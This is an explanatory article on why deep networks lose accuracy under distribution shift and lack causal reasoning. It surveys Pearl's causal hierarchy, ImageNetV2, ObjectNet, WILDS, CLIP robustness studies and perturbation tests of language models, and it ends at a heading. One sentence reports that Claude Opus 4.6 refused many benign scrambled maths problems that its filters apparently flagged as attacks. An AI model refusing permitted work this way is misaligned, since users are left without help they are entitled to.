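# Distribution shift, causal reasoning and systematic exploration as limits of deep learning

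## What are distribution shift, causal reasoning and systematic exploration?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are programs containing millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the programs turn example inputs into the right outputs. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use it. A number of researchers have argued that it has three connected weaknesses. Networks lose accuracy when the data they are used on differ from their training data, a difference called distribution shift. They learn correlations without learning what causes what. And a network that chooses actions, such as one controlling a robot, tends to settle on an answer before it has gathered enough information to rule out the alternatives.

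The vocabulary for these three weaknesses comes from different fields: statistics for distribution shift, the mathematics of causation for causal reasoning, and the study of learning by trial and error for systematic exploration.

### Training data and the data met later

Suppose a network has to name the animal in a photograph. Call the photograph x and the right answer y. Statisticians treat labelled photographs as coming from a probability distribution, p(x, y), which describes how likely each combination of photograph and label is. The training distribution produces the examples used to train the model, and the test distribution produces the cases the model is given afterwards, in testing or in use. Textbook theory assumes that the two distributions are the same and that each example is drawn independently. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed".

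Ideally one would choose the function f with the smallest risk, meaning the smallest average error over everything the distribution can produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[\text{loss}(y, f(x))\big]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows p. What one does have is m examples, so ordinary training makes the average error on those as small as possible:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{loss}(y_i, f(x_i))$$

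This is empirical risk minimisation. *From statistical to causal learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) explains why it works. If the family of functions is not too flexible for the number of examples, m, then with high probability the true risk exceeds the training error by at most a margin that shrinks as m grows. But the proof assumes i.i.d. data. Without such data the guarantee no longer holds, and a system that recognises cows well in their usual surroundings may miss one on a beach.

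A case from the training distribution is in-distribution, and a case from any other distribution is out-of-distribution. A domain is one source of data, such as one hospital or one style of drawing, so a model that moves between hospitals usually meets a shift. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the out-of-distribution risk with the same formula as R(f), but with a different distribution, p†, in place of p. The training error puts no limit on this risk without an assumption about how p† relates to p. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, state that nothing can be said about how a model will generalise if the i.i.d. assumption is dropped and not replaced.

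The usual replacements specify which part of p(x, y) changes and which stays the same. The distribution factors as either p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y), where the bar means "given".

- In covariate shift the inputs change, p(x), while the right answer for any given input does not. A spam filter trained on a student's mail and then installed for an accountant meets very different messages, though a message that is spam for one is spam for the other.
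- In label shift the frequency of the answers changes, p(y), while each answer still goes with the same sort of input. Flu looks much the same in July as in January, but far fewer of July's coughs are flu, and a program trained on winter patients will diagnose it too often.
- In concept shift the relation between input and answer changes, p(y|x). A flat at 900 euros a month may have been expensive twenty years ago and a bargain now, without a word of the advert changing. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes describe this as a change in the mechanism that connects the features to the label.

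Choosing among these already takes some knowledge of causes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends the label-shift assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, so the expected temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same in both countries, and only the distribution of altitudes differs. If the same data are instead split into the distribution of temperatures and the expected altitude at a given temperature, neither part reliably carries over from one country to the other.

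### Seeing and setting

Observing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. For example, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who did much to build the mathematics of causation, writes an intervention as do(X = x). P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody makes X be x.

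Schölkopf and von Kügelgen define X as having a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X such that setting X to one gives Y a different distribution than setting it to the other. They illustrate this with invented data on two genes, A and B, whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait of an organism. Knocking out A weakens the trait, but knocking out B doesn't affect it, because B and the trait are correlated only through a common cause. A common cause that makes two variables correlate when neither causes the other is called a confounder. Both genes are still good predictors of the trait as long as nobody intervenes, and much useful prediction needs no causal knowledge.

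A causal graph shows this kind of information with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Intervening on a variable erases the arrows that point into it, because the experimenter now sets its value. For gene B, this removes the link to the confounder, and B has no arrow of its own to the trait. When two variables X and Y correlate, X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or something else might cause both. Observing only X and Y, for any length of time, cannot show which is true without further assumptions.

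A full causal model also specifies how strongly each cause acts. It computes every variable from its direct causes and a noise term, U, which stands for everything the model leaves out. This is enough to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, suppose Y = 3X + U, where U is zero on average, and in one case X was 2 and Y was 6.5. U must have been 0.5 in that case, so if X had been 1, Y would have been 3.5. If X is instead set to 1 in a new case, U is unknown, so the model can only predict that Y will be 3 on average.

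Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, ranks the three sorts of question as levels. Level one is association, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Level two is intervention, such as whether aspirin will cure my headache. Level three is counterfactual, such as whether it was the aspirin that cured it. Answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one.

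### Agents, and how they get their data

The models discussed so far only observe, whereas an agent also acts within an environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then responds, sometimes with a reward, which is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's regret is how much less reward it collects than the best possible policy would. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to their actions.

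Someone new in town who has found one decent restaurant can go back there every night, or can try the others and risk some bad dinners. Going back is exploitation and trying the others is exploration. An agent that never explores may miss something much better, while one that never stops exploring makes little use of what it has learnt. Exploration is systematic when the agent chooses actions for the information they give, so that it covers the possibilities or rules them out in order. A newcomer who works down the street, skipping places already tried, is exploring systematically. Picking restaurants at random is also exploration, but it is less efficient.

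An agent's actions are interventions, so its own experience contains information that a passive observer's data lack. Schölkopf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning sometimes estimates do-probabilities directly, but that the problem becomes subtle again when an agent learns from a log of somebody else's actions. Agents also routinely face distribution shift. According to Goyal and Bengio, this happens because the agent and other agents change the environment, and because the agent keeps reaching places it has not seen before.

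### Two switches and a lamp

A room has a lamp and two switches, A and B, but only A is wired to the lamp. The tenant always flips both switches together. For a year, a log records the switches' positions and whether the lamp is on. A neural network must then learn from the log to predict whether the lamp is on.

The log contains only two situations: both switches up with the lamp on, and both down with the lamp off. Four simple rules fit the log.

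| Rule | Both down | Both up | Only A up | Only B up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp follows A (the truth) | off | on | on | off |
| Lamp follows B | off | on | off | on |
| Lamp needs both | off | on | off | off |
| Either switch will do | off | on | on | on |

All four rules have zero empirical risk, and a second year of the same log would not change that. All four would also score 100% on entries held back from training. The rule a network learns therefore depends on its inductive biases, the ways its design and training procedure favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

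Suppose a new tenant moves in and always has exactly one switch up, A half the time and B the other half. The rule "lamp follows B" is now always wrong, and the last two rules are wrong half the time. The wiring has not changed, so this is a covariate shift, though a severe one, because the new inputs could not have appeared in the log. Switch B was a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other domains. In causal terms, the old tenant's habit was a confounder, because it moved B and the lamp together. The new tenant breaks that link by setting each switch separately.

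An agent in the room can test the switches itself instead of waiting for a new tenant. It first puts up A alone. The lamp comes on, which rules out "follows B" and "needs both". It then puts up B alone. The lamp stays off, which rules out "either switch will do" and leaves only the true rule. These two trials identify the rule, which a year of watching could not do. Both are needed because two rules still fit the evidence after the first.

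It also takes an agent with some reason to try. An agent rewarded only for light can throw both switches every evening, collect the full reward with zero regret, and keep producing exactly the old log. Its ignorance doesn't reduce its reward until a switch jams. *CausalGame* (July 2026) tested language-model agents in games with hidden mechanisms and similarly found that high survival did not imply that the agent had understood the mechanism.

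Schölkopf and colleagues hold that a change of distribution always comes from a change in at least one causal mechanism, so any shift can be treated as an intervention, though usually an unintended one. For example, tastes may change, or the training data may come from a more carefully controlled setting than the one where the model has to work. They also hypothesize that small shifts usually affect only a few mechanisms, in which case a model that represented the mechanisms separately would have little to relearn. This is a conjecture about the world, and it is hard to exploit when the causal variables aren't given. In the lamp's log, the two switches are already labelled, but a photograph is a grid of pixels, none of which is a "cause" in any useful sense. They call the problem of finding the causal variables in such raw data causal representation learning.

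### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that deep learning cannot overcome these weaknesses, however much data and computing power it uses. The weak form is that standard training doesn't remove them and standard tests don't detect them. A single network that reliably did what the strong form rules out would refute the strong form. The weak form could still be true, because it is only about standard training and testing.

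The strong form of the claim comes mainly from Pearl. In the 2018 paper, he places deep learning on level one of the hierarchy, alongside ordinary curve-fitting, and argues that no amount of passive observation can reveal the effects of interventions. He extends the point to distribution shift, arguing that associations alone do not reveal which mechanism has changed. He concludes that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines".

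The others are closer to the weak form. Schölkopf and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, complain that much current practice consists of solving i.i.d. benchmarks and so fails to tackle generalisation from one problem to another. Goyal and Bengio call bigger datasets and more computing power "important but insufficient", but they want to extend deep learning by adding further inductive biases to neural networks. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton likewise wrote that current systems were less robust than humans to changes in distribution, and counted this among the things to improve.

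Strictly, Pearl's argument does not establish the strong form of the claim. It limits what any method can learn from passive data, but a neural network need not be restricted to such data. It can also learn from its own interventions if it acts, or from other people's if it reads about them. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl conceded that the restrictions no longer hold for language models, because text can contain information from levels two and three. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", because a program that has learnt the value of two chess moves by playing them can infer nothing about a third it never tried, or about the effect of doing both.

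The strong form still has defenders. In the January 2026 podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026), Pearl and the host, Sam Harris, discussed why language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), from July, counts causal reasoning among the best-supported requirements for general intelligence, and argues that a system that can only model statistical associations cannot reliably answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals. That claim is close to true by definition, but whether a trained network can only model statistical associations is a separate question.

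## How much accuracy do image and tabular models lose when data change?

Researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses under distribution shift by testing it twice, once on held-out data from its training source and once on data from somewhere else. The losses range from almost nothing to more than half of the accuracy, and the size of at least one well-known loss depended mostly on how people had picked the test images. Most of this evidence concerns photographs, and much of it starts from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories that was the main benchmark for image recognition through the 2010s.

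### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new ImageNet test set without shifting the data. They collected new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original test, and kept to a similar upload period. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and ticked those that showed a given category, such as goldfish. The share of workers who tick an image is its selection frequency. For each category, the researchers then drew ten new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images. The resulting set of 10,000 photographs is called ImageNetV2.

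Every model was less accurate on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a similar rebuild of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

The drop in accuracy does not seem to come from models overfitting the old test images. Researchers had been tuning their models against those images for almost ten years, so if overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than older models. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Chance does not explain the drop either, because a sample of 10,000 images measures a model's accuracy to within about one point.

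The choice of photographs did matter. When Recht and colleagues instead took the ten candidates per category with the highest selection frequency, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, rather than 11.8 points lower. Both new sets came from the same pool of Flickr images and were correctly labeled.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency. Most Flickr candidates are poor examples of their category, so if one scores 75%, its true frequency is probably lower. An ImageNet photograph with the same score has already passed a quality filter, so its true frequency is probably higher than the Flickr image's. Matching the scores therefore pairs harder new images with easier old ones. With 40 workers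 per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained, give or take 1.5.

So most of the drop comes from harder photographs, but whatever makes them harder seems to affect networks much more than it affects people. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both versions of ImageNet.

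### Odd angles and other hospitals

ImageNetV2 was designed to match the original ImageNet as closely as possible. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead collected photographs with random backgrounds, object rotations and camera angles. Chairs in ordinary photo collections mostly stand upright in rooms, so a network can get a good score partly by recognising the room, a cue that ObjectNet removes. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 categories. ImageNet shares 113 of these categories, so ImageNet models can take the test without retraining. Their performance dropped by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet.

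Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the ObjectNet test was partly unfair. ImageNet photographs often show one isolated object, whereas ObjectNet scenes are cluttered, and the models had to name the right object without being told where it was. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from failing to find the object rather than failing to recognise it. According to Taori and colleagues, Borji still found a substantial drop after allowing for doubtful labels.

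For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each field to assemble ten data sets with shifts that arise in actual applications, rather than shifts built to test networks. Each data set is divided into domains. A model that learns to find heads of wheat in European fields may do badly in North American ones because of the shift, or because the wheat grows more densely there and is harder for any model to pick out. To separate these causes, they trained a second model on a mixture that included the new domain, where they had enough data, and compared both models on the same new images. The second model did much better, so the difficulty of the images did not fully explain the first model's errors.

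The table gives results for five of the image tasks. All the models are standard networks of the time, trained by empirical risk minimisation.

| Task | What changes | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in a tissue slide | hospital | accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animal in a camera-trap photo | camera | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Land use in a satellite image | year and region | accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
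| Heads of wheat in a field | place and time | accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Altered gene in a cell image | laboratory batch | accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |

The first row covers a medical data set, Camelyon17, which contains small image patches of tissue from breast-cancer patients at five hospitals. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. The task is to classify each patch by whether it contains tumour, so guessing would score about 50%. The model loses more than half of its advantage over guessing at a hospital that was not in its training data. Camelyon17 is a benchmark, not a product in clinical use, but a developer who tested only on slides from the original hospitals would have seen 93% accuracy and missed this loss. Training methods designed to prevent this kind of loss did no better at the new hospital.

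Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large drops in accuracy, so these figures do not measure the average loss in practice. They also examined real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, and left them out. In one, models used tabular records of police stops to predict whether the person stopped had an illegal weapon, with shifts across race and location. Others involved recognising objects from a car in different places and judging the sentiment of reviews by different users. One data set is little evidence about tabular models in general, but it shows that a change of domain does not always reduce accuracy appreciably.

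### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues had noticed something odd in their results. If each model is a point on a graph, with its old accuracy across and its new accuracy up, the points lie very nearly on a straight line. For ImageNetV2 the line is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

with both accuracies in per cent. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to see how far this pattern extends. It held for rebuilt test sets, for artificial fog, and for the satellite images in WILDS. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models on ImageNetV2 and for 98.4% on the satellite images, once they had stretched the axes in a way explained below. On CIFAR-10, methods that predate deep learning, such as nearest-neighbour search, fell on the same line as neural networks. Training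 for longer, changing the settings or using anything from 1% to 80% of the training images moved a model along the line but not off it.

Existing theory did not predict this. Its guarantees have the form

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where D and D′ are the two distributions and d is some measure of the distance between them. This only says that the two accuracies cannot be too far apart. It allows models to scatter anywhere within that band.

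Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce a line. Give every image a difficulty τ and every network a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy works out as

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

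Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides undoes the curve and leaves a linear function of s on the right. (This is the stretching of the axes, called a probit scale.) A second test set has its own μ and σ, but its stretched accuracy is also a linear function of the same s, so the two stretched accuracies lie on a line when plotted against each other. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. In the model, a line would mean that networks differ in skill but the same images are hard for all of them. A network could leave the line only if different images were hard for it.

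The line also changes what counts as robustness. A new model that scores higher on ImageNetV2 than its predecessors may simply be better at ImageNet. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the accuracy that the line predicts. They illustrate the need for it with two invented models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. With the ImageNetV2 line as β, the prediction for the first model is 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so its effective robustness is 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points. The same sum for the model with 90% gives a prediction of 79.7% and an effective robustness of −3.7 points, even though its accuracy is higher on both tests.

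Real models fell far short of 6.4 points on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them robust, and almost all lay on or close to the line. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, but even they gained little. A network trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. A large training set did not guarantee even a small gain, as one network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

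### Where the line fails

The tissue slides are the most worrying exception. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Accuracy on the familiar slides therefore did not show which networks would fail. Averaging each network over ten training runs did not remove the scatter, and randomly altering the training images only partly reduced it.

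Some kinds of artificial noise also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation between models. It accounted for 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. Taori and colleagues found a bend instead of a line on ImageNet-A, a test made up of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Models weaker than that network scored close to chance, and accuracy rose steeply for stronger ones.

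The line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy can even slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments with mislabelled training data, on coloured handwritten digits and on a version of the satellite images that includes a shortcut. Models that did better in-distribution also did better out-of-distribution when few labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. On the satellite images, the slope turned downwards only when training continued until the network had fitted the wrong labels too, and stopping earlier restored the usual upward slope.

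### CLIP and the drawings

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model whose accuracy under shift seemed to be far above the line. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web to predict which caption belongs to which image. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a written description of each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest. It can therefore take the ImageNet test without having trained on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that this reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

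Radford and colleagues also reported two results that call for caution about CLIP's robustness. When they fitted a classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's training labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly and most of the effective robustness disappeared. CLIP also scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which a simple statistical method applied to the raw pixels does better. CLIP's training data contained almost no images resembling those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation itself and instead relies on a training set so varied that all data will be in-distribution, which they called "a naive assumption".

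Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, ruled out the explanation that CLIP is robust because captions teach a network something that labels do not. They trained CLIP models on ImageNet photographs with captions, and these models fell on roughly the same line as ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. CLIP's robustness therefore had to come from the 400 million images it was originally trained on, though this comparison does not show which property of those images was responsible.

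CLIP may have done well because its training data included images similar to those in the tests. Two of the tests on which it did best are ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of ImageNet's categories, and ImageNet-R, which has paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Such pictures are common on the web. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this explanation using LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that, so the remaining images were no closer to the test than ImageNet is. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and they trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

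The new CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, was 44.8%, down from 50.2%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same 68.3% accuracy on the standard test would be expected to score about 14% on the drawings. The new CLIP model still beat that expected score by about 31 points, a gap called effective robustness, so near-copies of the test images could not be the main reason for the gap.

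In a later study, the same group removed the whole style instead of the near-copies (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, published at ICLR 2025). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the picture kept fine texture, and used most of these to train a domain classifier. They set the classifier strictly enough that about 98% of the images it accepted as natural were natural. This gave them LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million photographs, and a separate set of 16 million renditions. They also removed stray photographs from the drawing tests and stray drawings from the photograph tests. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models trained on four sets of equal size.

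| 57 million training images | Photographs | Drawings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing drawings from the training data cuts accuracy on drawings by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changes. The two studies are compatible because the pruned data of 2023 still contained many drawings. Using their domain classifier, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of those data, around 11 million images, were renditions. The earlier experiment had deleted a sketch of a dog if it closely resembled one in the test set, but had kept many other sketches. CLIP therefore needs drawings in its training data to do well on drawings, but they don't have to closely resemble the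 test images.

This partly explains why CLIP is more accurate on shifted data than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, the model trained only on photographs kept all of CLIP's effective robustness. That may be real generalisation to odd angles and settings, or photographs on the web may already include more odd angles than ImageNet does. Nobody has filtered out those photographs in the same way. The study is also small by the standards of web-trained models. On drawings, models trained on photographs alone reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on random web images, and this ratio stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million. The researchers expect it to hold for larger sets, which is plausible but an extrapolation.

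The results are fairly encouraging for somebody who only wants a model that works on drawings. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point and raised it on drawings by 23 points. The more photographs a model had seen, the fewer drawings it needed to reach a given accuracy on them. The best overall mixture was between equal parts and three to one, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind should be in the majority. It is photographs in the text and renditions in a figure caption. None of this requires a new kind of network, so the loss on drawings is poor evidence for the strong form of the claim. But the added data helped by bringing drawings into the training distribution, and that doesn't help with a style that nobody thought to collect.

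### Unseen combinations

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP can, for example, recognise a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and cats but sketches only of cats. They trained the models on captioned photographs plus images in up to five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They tested each model on categories it had never seen in the test style, except in one comparison that showed the best achievable result. The models were small research models, trained on between about half a million and 10 million images.

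A model trained almost entirely on photographs reached 19.5% accuracy on the test sketches. Adding the four other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy to 30.1%, so variety of style helps even with a style that is missing from training. But also adding sketches of other categories lowered accuracy to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model, having seen sketches of only certain categories, had learnt to assign any sketch to one of those. To check, they replaced these sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. A model trained on sketches of the tested categories themselves reached 44.3%.

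They suggest that this also explains the 2023 result. Deleting near-copies of the test sketches from LAION still leaves many sketches of other things and many other styles. Their own models did best on unseen combinations under these conditions.

The model trained on the most varied set, however, recognised 50.7% of doodles from categories it had seen as doodles and 1.7% of doodles from categories it had not. Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions, half of which named the style, had taught the model to separate doodles from other pictures. When they retrained it with captions that never mentioned style, its final representations of doodles overlapped with those of other pictures, but its accuracy on the unseen categories was 0.7%. They also traced which neurons contributed most to each answer, and found that doodles shared fewer of them with the other styles than those styles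 shared with one another. The model had apparently learnt to recognise doodles with partly separate neurons, and what it had learnt about dogs from photographs and paintings did not carry over to doodles of dogs.

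## Do language models fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could test how CLIP performs without drawings in its training data because they could sort a public collection of web images. Outsiders can rarely run this kind of test on the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and the companies that train them seldom publish what it contains. When such a model solves a problem, an outsider usually can't tell whether a very similar problem was in the training data.

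Language models also have more than one training distribution. After the first stage, companies train the model on instructions paired with good answers, and then often on people's preferences between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that an input can be in-distribution for one stage and out-of-distribution for another. For example, a coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of web text but none of the instruction data. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow the instruction, though it may well know how to write the code.

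"Unfamiliar" can mean several things. For a model that has read thousands of train puzzles and thousands of sonnets, a train puzzle with new departure times is a new instance of a familiar problem, while a train puzzle written as a sonnet is a new combination of familiar things. A game invented this morning, whose rules the model has to work out from three sample rounds, is a new kind of problem. The border between new combinations and new kinds is blurred, because most new problems can be broken into familiar parts if divided finely enough. A question about yesterday's news is a separate matter, since the model lacks the fact it needs.

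### Familiar problems with something changed

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic word problems, and it is so widely used as a test that some of its questions may have leaked into training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Every version of a question needs the same reasoning, so a model that has learnt the method should do equally well on all of them. Most of the 25 models tested scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models.

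Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Such clauses lowered the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3-mini, by more than 65 points, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause did not restore its accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

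Later work has weakened both findings. A score of 80 on the 100 original questions has a standard error of four points, so a drop of a few points may be chance. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights, using a statistical model that lets each question have its own difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change on the new versions. The researchers also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges alike, so some of the lost accuracy may come from harder arithmetic. Eight is still more than would be expected from chance alone, and 100 questions are too few to detect small losses in the other twelve. The study did not test OpenAI's models or questions with irrelevant clauses.

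*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the irrelevant-clause test in March 2026. The original clauses were never public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each was truly irrelevant, and passed 117 of 945. One rejected clause, from a basketball problem, was that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could reasonably lead a reader to adjust the total. With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. With the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost zero to two points of accuracy, which is within the margin of error.

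The GPT-4o result is the most informative of these because that version was already available when Mirzadeh and colleagues published. Improvements in the model therefore can't explain why its loss nearly vanished. Ambiguous questions probably explain much of the original drop, but they don't explain all of it. For example, o1-mini subtracted five small kiwis even though their size didn't affect the count.

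More recent models cope with most changes of this kind. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) applied seven types of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Distracting text caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

School arithmetic may now be too easy to reveal much. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils. It disguises each problem in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or alternating its words with those of another problem. Where a disguise needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule. The model then faces a new combination of tasks, decoding the text and solving the problem. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53%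 and 47% for two smaller open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

Even Gemini did much worse on the 2024 problems when the text ran up and down the columns of a grid (65%) than when the same text ran back and forth along the rows (99%). The two layouts are about equally hard for a person with a pencil, but a language model receives text as one long line of short chunks, so letters that are neighbours in a column are far apart in its input. Some failures may also be due to the length limit, since answers that reached it counted as wrong.

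Problems can also be unfamiliar because of their size. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (May 2026) tested models on logic problems of increasing size. Gemini 3.1 stayed close to perfect on the larger problems and GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse, while GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest. Claude Opus 4.5 already did poorly on very small problems, so its low score is little evidence of how well it generalises from small problems to large ones.

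Tests of this type can show that a score depends on the wording of the questions, but they are less reliable for showing that it doesn't. GSM-Symbolic has been public since 2024, so a newer model that passes may have trained on its templates or similar ones.

### Small models trained on known data

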